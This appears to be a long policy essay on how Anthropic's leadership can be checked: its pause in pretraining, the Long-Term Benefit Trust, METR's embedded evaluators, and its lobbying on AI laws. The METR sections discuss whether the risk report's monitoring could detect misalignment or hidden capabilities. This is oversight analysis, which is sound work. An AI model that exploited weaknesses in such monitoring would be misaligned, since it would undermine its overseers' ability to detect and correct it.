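| Use of each new frontier-advancing model to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | A first step towards a speed limit |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei on the delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Amodei says that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. He wrote that he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

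Amodei calls the six-week delay in pretraining very substantial, given how closely the companies are competing. In his response to the essay, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that it will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026). He suspects his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic hasn't stopped its research, and its staff can use the time to improve existing models and prepare the next run.

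Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI is taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively.

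Lifland measures how much time the world gains from the delay, while Amodei discusses what Anthropic loses. But if the delay hardly slows Anthropic's progress, it also hardly reduces the company's lead. The best argument for the delay is that six weeks of work on security and alignment makes the next model safer to train, a benefit that Lifland's estimate of speed doesn't cover.

A reader of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a group of models and would now spend its computing power on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that such a public lie would be very risky, because an employee might expose it and Anthropic would lose a great deal of trust for a small gain. That makes an outright lie unlikely, but Anthropic could still have given a flattering description of a gap in pretraining that would have happened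 in some form regardless, and no employee would feel obliged to report that.

Another commenter pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic could wait without falling further behind its main rival. He also thought critics were overlooking the capabilities work Anthropic was giving up by moving a significant number of researchers to alignment and safety. If the company keeps them there, the move could matter more than the six weeks.

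Business reasons could also explain parts of the announcement. Better security for the weights stops competitors from stealing Anthropic's most valuable property. Stronger filters reduce the chance that the government will shut off another model, as it did with Fable 5 in June, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who would lose money if that happened. The timing was also politically convenient, because voters had just given Democrats a House majority that wanted to regulate AI, and a company hoping to shape the law benefits from already doing some of what it would require.

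The delay still has some value as evidence. In February Anthropic had argued that a unilateral pause would help nobody, but nine months later it held back a training run without waiting for its rivals, probably because the consequences were tolerable. The six-week delay was far short of the long, expensive pause that Mowshowitz said would prove him wrong about the company.

Anthropic's decision in January about whether to extend the delay will be more informative than its original decision in November. Anthropic chose the minimum length of the original delay itself, presumably knowing roughly what it would cost. An extension would be harder to plan for, especially if OpenAI or Google had started training a stronger model by then. If Anthropic resumes on schedule, outsiders will need to know what standard of security and alignment it required, and whether it met that standard or resumed only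 because the date had arrived.

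## Who can check or overrule them

In January Amodei will have to judge whether Anthropic's security and alignment are good enough to resume training its next model. If years of running a business have distorted his judgement, he will have trouble noticing, so someone else would have to see the evidence and have the power to act on it. Outside evaluators now see much of the evidence but can't give the company orders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most of the board, but it relies on others to tell it what the models can do.

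### What the trust controls

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but rarely forces them to. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so people harmed by a model can't bring such a case unless they own shares. Delaware law also protects almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it. The flotation made suing easier. In a private company the plaintiffs need 2% of all the shares, but in a listed one they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price.

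The trust is meant to add some compulsion. Lawyers who helped design it explain in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees hold special Class T shares, which let them elect a growing number of directors. Anthropic planned for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and promised that they would choose a majority of the board by 2027. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that the directors they chose became a majority in April 2026, when they appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. A year earlier they had chosen Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix.

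The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who had worked with Amodei on OpenAI's two-person safety team, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. Both had left by spring 2024, Christiano to work on AI safety for the US government and Matheny to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, became chair. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined later, and Anthropic praised his background in law, governance and international affairs.

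Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, and it matters most in the disputes the trust exists for. A trustee with a background in health or law can pick capable directors but would find it hard to tell a chief executive that the alignment tests on a new model are unconvincing.

The trust does not appear to have publicly opposed management on anything. In February 2026, Anthropic's board had to consult it before withdrawing the promise to pause, and if any trustee objected, they did so privately. An effective trust could have this record, because managers may never make a bad proposal if they expect the trustees to block it, but so could a trust that always deferred to management.

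### Who can end the trust

Anthropic created five classes of common stock for its IPO and sold only one to the public, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, sets out who can vote on what.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
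|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

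According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the trust can appoint four of the board's seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats. If the trust's four directors agreed, they could outvote the other three and dismiss Amodei. On paper, this is a much stronger check than Meta's shareholders have on Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the company's votes.

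The founders can remove that check by dissolving the trust, which NPR reports takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described how this might happen. If the trustees wanted to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could join forces to "neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz also concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both descriptions suggest that employees' Class E shares count in this vote. If the founders' 50.1% counted too, the founders wouldn't need the employees' votes.

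Under the original rules in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who helped design the trust described this as a failsafe for stockholders in case the trustees misused their position. According to a Harvard Law paper that Fortune (2026) reported on in June, Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's but hasn't resolved the tension between mission and money. The paper also highlighted the investors' power to terminate the trust.

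Under the new rule, investors can't end the trust if even one founder refuses. This is an improvement if the danger is shareholders pushing reluctant founders into recklessness. It helps much less if the founders' own priorities have drifted, because the people the trust is supposed to check would be deciding whether to keep it.

The unanimity rule protects the trust more if the founders think independently. Suppose, for illustration, that in some future dispute each of the seven has an 80% chance of wanting to end the trust. The chance that they all agree to end it is 0.8⁷, or about 21%, if they decide independently, and 80% if they always think alike. They are unlikely to decide independently, because they left OpenAI together, have run a company together since and own equal stakes in it.

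The employees also have a lot at stake. NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 staff at an estimated $232 billion, or more than $10 million each on average even if the figure includes the founders. A safety decision that took 10% off the share price would cost them about $23 billion on paper. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the new wealth to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". But many employees joined because they were worried about AI. Some, like the one who wrote down conditions for leaving, might side with the trustees, and if the founders do need employees' votes, that could save the trust.

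On the day the shares began trading, Amodei answered such doubts by promising that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. He also said that having more money would make it easier for the company to do the right thing. The last claim has some merit. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that, before going public, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it doesn't need to please investors to cover its immediate costs.

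But Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic sounded less determined when addressing investors in its prospectus. Apart from the evaluators, it presented pacing as something the industry must do together, and it said it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve recursive self-improvement. Five weeks later it delayed a training run on its own, so it was willing to do at least a little more than the prospectus suggested. Companies have legal reasons to be cautious about what they promise in a prospectus, while a chief executive speaking at the stock exchange has good reason to sound bold. Neither the prospectus nor the speech specifies what would count as safe enough.

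Mowshowitz reads the rules as giving the trust control of the company once enough founders leave, so the trust's position should strengthen over time. If Amodei's forecasts are right, it may gain control too late for the most important decisions.

### OpenAI's five days

OpenAI's directors had even clearer legal authority in November 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the business, most directors owned no shares in it, and they could dismiss the chief executive without any investor's approval. The six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

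That autumn, at the outsiders' request, Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever, who was both chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but had been waiting for the board's membership to change so that most directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

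On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman. Their only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned the same day. By late Tuesday, the four had agreed to take Altman back.

Several pressures reinforced one another and undid the decision. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power. On Monday its chief executive offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow, so staff could leave without giving up their careers. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. They also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

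The directors had little to counter this with. They never gave the staff a detailed account of what Altman had done. Murati, whom they had made interim chief executive, backed his return. According to press reports at the time, the directors also asked Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, and Amodei declined. By Monday Sutskever had signed the employees' letter himself and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. He, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats in the settlement.

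The complaints about Altman were mainly about honesty rather than safety, and money wasn't the only reason employees backed him. Many liked him, and some presumably signed the letter threatening to resign because everyone around them was signing. Still, the board's authority depended on people who could leave and on a supplier that could hire them. Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem with far more money involved, and Anthropic's founders and employees wouldn't need to threaten to resign, because the rules already give them a way to abolish the trust by vote.

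OpenAI now has one check that doesn't depend on its staff or investors. It reorganised in October 2025 under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can hold it to conditions that its directors can't drop on their own. One observer told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock market listing, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked them to modify the agreement, since Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

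### What DeepMind's founders asked for

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, its founders, Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, obtained a promise of an ethics board and limits on military use, according to press accounts of the deal. For years afterwards they sought independence through a separate legal structure, at one point similar to a nonprofit's, arguing that a single corporation shouldn't control such a powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

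Google had little reason to agree. It owned DeepMind, covered its heavy losses and supplied its computing power, and the founders had little leverage beyond threatening to leave. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of both. That gave him more influence over Google's AI, but no legal right to refuse Google's demands. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles.

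The Google case is a good argument for settling control before taking outside money, as Anthropic's founders did. OpenAI's board lost the staff's support despite its legal authority, and DeepMind's founders lacked that authority even though their staff respected them. Anthropic's founders have a good deal of both legal authority and staff support, which protects the company's mission from outsiders as long as the founders themselves keep to it.

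### Evaluators with desks and laptops

The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September 2026 have employee-like access, so they can check training and the company's safety practices as well as finished models. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

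Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

Donors pay for METR's work, but the companies it assesses give it access and free use of their models. METR publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. Anthropic's own criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own its shares or depend on it for money or operations. METR meets the criteria on shares and money more easily than the one on operations, since it can't assess what Anthropic doesn't let it see. Its funding could also become harder to keep independent. Anthropic's employees have pledged tens of billions of dollars to charity, and AI safety is an obvious cause for them, so evaluators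 funded by donations may need to decide whether to accept gifts whose size depends on Anthropic's share price.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes under the new arrangement, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

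### What METR found

METR's most critical assessment came out on 20 October, although its reviewers had worked under older and weaker terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

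Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if something did go wrong. The report also included Claude's review of the argument.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

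This agreement is worrying because safety that depends on a model's limited capabilities won't last as models improve, and Anthropic's business is improving them. Alignment work and monitoring were supposed to prevent a catastrophe after that point, but METR found those parts unconvincing. The review also shows why access matters, because nobody who read only the public report could have known about the missing examples.

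METR published two further pieces on 5 November, after it had seen much more. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured how much AI was speeding up the company's own work.

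| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of research speed, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | Extensive private data |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | To veto it or remove any part | To remove any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic said the November removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing such information could reflect reasonable caution or a wish to protect trade secrets. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, though it found some hard to describe without revealing them.

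A right to remove any non-public information is much broader than the narrow categories Anthropic had described three weeks earlier, though the assessment may have fallen under a separate agreement. Even so, outsiders could not check most of the evidence behind METR's judgement in the first important test of deep access.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a few days after Amodei's September essay, answers no. Gyges objects that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated, METR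 would probably have to step aside.

The field's history supports the complaint about closeness. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and Christiano was also one of Anthropic's first trustees. Karnofsky worked with METR before he rewrote the RSP for Anthropic. Nothing suggests either acted improperly. But an evaluator who might one day want a job at Anthropic, with shares worth millions, has a reason not to make enemies there. American law requires auditors to wait a year before taking certain senior financial posts at a company they have audited, and a similar rule for safety evaluators would be easy to adopt.

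There also seem to be too few evaluators. Six among 5,300 employees is about one for every 880, though METR doesn't need to monitor employees in areas such as sales. Finding independent experts is harder than adding staff, because most people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have worked for the companies that build them or have friends who do.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Readers would still have to trust METR not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust it to make the right call on every difficult question. If evaluators published only an overall verdict, nobody could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, and companies could choose the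 friendly ones.

Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing", because auditors check specific claims against settled rules. AI companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify, and there is no agreed way to measure the risk. She would rather evaluators investigate like scientists, looking for evidence that companies haven't produced. Publication would let rival companies copy methods that work. It would also bring in outside scientists, who stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain much less than employees do from going faster.

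This is a good answer to the worry about friendships, but it works only to the extent that companies allow publication. In September, Cotra expected some material to be removed, and cited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as a case where careful readers could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment can't do that, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

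METR's conduct so far is the better evidence of its independence. It called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate and disputed whether a threshold had been crossed, which an organisation afraid of losing access would hardly have done. But both times it agreed that the overall risk was low, so Anthropic could publish the criticism and carry on. A harder test will come if METR concludes that the risk is too high while Anthropic wants to continue. METR couldn't order Anthropic to stop and, as Karpf objected, it has no government backing.

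The trust could act on such a finding, and because it can request outside reviews itself, the trustees don't have to rely on what management tells them about the models. If METR published a warning, the trustees could also show employees a detailed reason from outside the boardroom before those employees had to choose a side, which OpenAI's directors couldn't do in 2023.

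## What laws they have asked for and opposed

METR can criticise Anthropic's risk reports, but only a law could force the company to act on the criticism. The laws Anthropic's leaders support are therefore evidence of how much power they want others to have to stop them. Amodei told senators in 2023 that safety tests should be compulsory, and a year later California considered a bill that would have bound his company.

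### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down, and they could have been held liable in court for catastrophes. The original version would also have created a new state agency and let the attorney general sue before any harm had happened.

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators that it would support California's SB 1047 only if they amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, rather than enforce particular precautions beforehand. It also wanted to drop the new agency the bill would have created. Critics say it also tried to remove a requirement for cloud companies to identify large customers. That requirement would have affected Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. Legislators accepted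 many of the changes. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Amodei described his work on the bill in a December 2026 post, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reproduced in Chinese. He had concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and all of them hated it. For several weeks he spent hours a day on the bill while running a company of 500 people. He sketched alternative versions, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and phoned the governor. He also tried to soften the other companies' opposition and thinks he nearly succeeded. One investor, he writes, made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

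The veto supports his view that the original bill had little chance, since even the weaker one failed. It doesn't show that Anthropic's amendments were all tactical, because a company trying to win over its rivals would have asked for many of the same changes as one that didn't want the state to sue it before anything had gone wrong. But if Anthropic had only wanted the bill to fail, staying silent would have been easier.

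### State laws and the attempt to freeze them

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei opposed this in a New York Times essay on 5 June and asked for federal transparency rules instead. The freeze would have spared Anthropic much regulation, so his opposition is better evidence of his priorities than most of his public statements. But he also accepted in the essay that a federal transparency standard could later replace state laws, and Anthropic already published most of what such a standard would require.

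The Senate removed the freeze, and in September California passed SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. Amodei says the company had drafted something stronger, but the bill's author had to compromise so that a second large company would be at least neutral.

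In June 2026 Amodei listed New York's RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. A year earlier, though, his co-founder Jack Clark had criticised a version of it, warning that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Critics called this warning plainly false, because the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training.

Amodei says that since SB 53, Anthropic has pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in passing one in Illinois that he considers the strongest in the country. He thinks this advocacy partly explains why parts of the government have been hostile to Anthropic.

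CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest ones failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. Amodei would take this as proof that he had to be pragmatic, but it is also consistent with the argument a critic could make that the industry, including Anthropic, lets through only bills that require what it already does.

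Anthropic has also spent money on politics, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. The group's main opponent, Leading the Future, had raised about $125 million by then, with large contributions from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In June Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for its own proposals on testing models and on job losses. This spending makes regulation more likely, but it also gives Anthropic more say over its content.

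### The leaked federal draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with a few congressional offices. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 37-page draft. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and adds a revenue test of $500 million. The biggest developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model for an initial 45 days.

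In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found some good provisions in Anthropic's draft bill, on security and on the risks of automated research, but thought it weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as safe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws on safety disclosure, incident reports and evaluation, including SB 53, and would stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

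To block a model, Commerce would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who was "viscerally angry" about the bill, noticed that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

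Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and suspending it would cost the developer and its users $1 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion, so a judge who weighed that against the cost of suspension would suspend the model. If the judge's instructions mention only the $1 billion, the judge has less reason to suspend it and may not regard a 2% chance as an imminent risk.

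Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics within days, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. Cimino said that any override of state law should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised to revise that part. He said the risk threshold came from California law but agreed that it should probably be reconsidered. He defended the role of the courts on the grounds that the power to halt a model could be abused. Anthropic had some reason to worry about this, since in the previous eight months the government had labeled it a supply chain risk and forced two of its models offline. Mowshowitz replied that some AI accidents can't be undone, so the government must be able to take a model down first and defend the decision afterwards.

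In December Amodei admitted that he had never read the draft. He described it as a quick attempt to put Anthropic's June proposal into legal language at the request of some congressional offices, and took responsibility for presenting it like a complete bill and for overriding too much state law. He also wrote that Anthropic asks for the same things in private as in public, which is wrong at least about evaluators. His June essay proposed that models be tested by a government agency, or by private organisations that the government had authorised and inspected. The draft that lawmakers received was weaker, because it let private evaluators certify themselves. Carelessness may explain the difference.

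### The five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposed five elements for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally. They would also have to submit to testing and auditing, accept embedded evaluators, and wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The law could delay or block a model that isn't safe enough.

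| Subject | Leaked draft, September 2026 | Amodei, November and December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State safety laws | Overrides those on disclosure, incidents and evaluation | Federal law is mainly a minimum, and states may go further in most areas |
| Outside checks | Self-certified evaluators, every 180 days | Compulsory tests and audits, plus embedded evaluators |
| Speed | No general pacing rules | A waiting period between generations |
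| Blocking a model | Commerce must persuade a court | Delay or block unsafe models, preferably through a set procedure such as the courts |
| Lawsuits over harm | State common law still applies | Obeying the new law gives no protection from liability |

Amodei's position on state law has changed. In 2025 he was willing to let a federal transparency standard replace state laws, and in September 2026 his company was circulating a draft that overrode many of them. Two months later he wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", but only "in most areas". Mowshowitz strongly agrees with the new position and with Amodei's view that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care.

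Cimino had explained in October that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that didn't restrain the states. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats then won both houses. Anthropic therefore had less need to offer that concession. This is consistent with Amodei's strategy of seeking the strongest law that can pass, and it also means that his public position depends a good deal on who is in power. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) found little enthusiasm for that position outside Anthropic, even after the Democrats' win.

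He has moved much less on who can block a model. In December he argued that an agency with unlimited power to block releases may approve things carelessly because nobody forces it to follow a rigorous process. An agency that has to justify itself in court, he said, is often stricter in practice. This is a fair point about agencies that have to explain all their decisions, but under the leaked draft Commerce would have to justify a decision to block a model and not a decision to leave it alone. A rule that made officials give reasons for both would fit his argument better.

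### Is it regulatory capture?

Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, accuses Anthropic of trying to write its own laws. After Amodei's December post, 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) collected angrier versions of this accusation, including the charge that the strict rules he supports are aimed at open-source rivals. Amodei says he read up on the economics of regulatory capture in 2024 and concluded that it happens in some industries, but that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes little sense.

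When regulation favors large companies, the usual reason is that compliance has a fixed cost. If outside evaluations cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $500 million in revenue would pay 4% of it, and one with $50 billion would pay 0.04%. The revenue test in Anthropic's draft would exempt start-ups from the main duties, which weakens the charge that the rules favor large companies, but the burden relative to revenue would still be far greater for a mid-sized rival than for Anthropic.

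The proposed duties differ a lot in what they would cost Anthropic.

| Proposed duty | What Anthropic already does | Extra cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Publishes regular Risk Reports | Low |
| Testing and auditing | Works with outside testers it chooses | Low, unless the government sets tough standards |
| Embedded evaluators | Has had a METR team since October | Low in money, some risk to secrets |
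| Waiting period | 14 days, as an experiment | High at the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests |
| Blocking unsafe models | Decides for itself what to hold back | Possibly most of a model's revenue |

A cynic could easily explain the measures in the first three rows, since they would require rivals to do things Anthropic already does. The waiting period is much harder to explain that way. Anthropic relies heavily on Claude to build its next models, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. A company with weaker models would give up less by waiting to use them. An equal wait for everyone would help the leader keep its place, but it would also take away the leader's best chance to pull further ahead.

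Giving a regulator the power to block models would be especially hard on open-source developers. A court can order Anthropic to switch off Claude, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a cautious regulator would want to be stricter about open models before their release. That strictness would help Anthropic commercially, but it would also be sensible if the dangers are real, so the effect on open-source rivals doesn't reveal Anthropic's motive.

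The worst parts of the leaked draft are self-certified evaluators, a regulator that can't update its standards and a one-sided court test. These protect every large developer from the government rather than burden Anthropic's rivals. Hashim thinks they came from a company trying to protect itself after the executive branch had attacked it, which seems more likely than a plan to crush competitors. OpenAI's June framework, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines, also explained how state law would be overridden in much more detail than how models would be measured or which bodies would assess them.

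### What would tell the two apart

A careful company will naturally ask for laws that hold its rivals to the same standards. If Anthropic pays for filters and evaluators while its rivals don't, it is at a disadvantage, which a law making everyone pay would remove. An honest company and a cynical one would therefore both propose requiring much of what Anthropic already does. Neely (2026) describes the remaining worry well in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, warning that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet.

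A more revealing proposal would set requirements that Anthropic might fail to meet. It could let the government choose the evaluators and tighten their standards without a new act of Congress, or let officials suspend a model immediately and defend the decision in court within days. A cynical company has no reason to offer either, because both would give power over its most valuable product to people whose decisions it can't predict. An honest company might still object, since a hostile administration could misuse the same power, and Anthropic has had more experience of that than its rivals. Anthropic could reduce that risk by proposing quick appeals and a duty to publish reasons, while still letting the government act first.

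Amodei says Anthropic will support state and federal bills, or propose amendments, depending on how well they fit his five principles, and that he will be closely involved over the coming months. In 2024 Anthropic's amendments weakened a strict bill. The charge of capture will be much harder to sustain if a bill in 2027 contains a long waiting period and real standards for evaluators, and Anthropic lobbies to keep them even though its own lawyers would rather take them out.

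## Whether their companies raise rivals' standards or speed up the race

Until a law binds every developer, Anthropic can make other companies' models safer only by influencing what those companies do. It also influences how fast they develop AI. Amodei's claim that the world is safer with Anthropic in it depends on the safety improvements at other companies outweighing any harm from a faster race.

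### The spread of safety frameworks

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, no other company had published anything like it. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By March 2026, Williams and Freund had counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks. They say these documents became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

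| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of danger | AI Safety Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | Critical Capability Levels |
| Growth in effective compute before new tests | Fourfold | Twofold | Sixfold |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause training or delay release | No release at "high", no further development at "critical" | Hold back release or development, or add other precautions |

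The frameworks are too alike for coincidence, but OpenAI and Google did not necessarily just copy Anthropic. Christiano and METR were promoting the same approach to the whole industry. The British government asked leading companies to describe such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish them. Some of the 11 were therefore keeping a promise to governments rather than matching a rival.

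That is still roughly how a race to the top is supposed to end, with a voluntary practice becoming an obligation. Officials probably found it easier to ask for a framework once a serious company had written one. But governments seem to have done more to bring this about than the recruits and customers Amodei often credits.

The laws also adopted the form of these policies more than their strictest requirements. SB 53, for example, lets each developer decide how much danger should stop a release. A promise to pause could have slowed a company down, but each company remained free to rewrite its promise.

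### Copying the loopholes

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all revised their safety policies to account for what rivals do. In October 2024 Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a careless rival was about to build an equally dangerous model. The following February, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection, though it promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that competitor. Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which lists steps for the industry separately, resembles Google DeepMind's from a year earlier.

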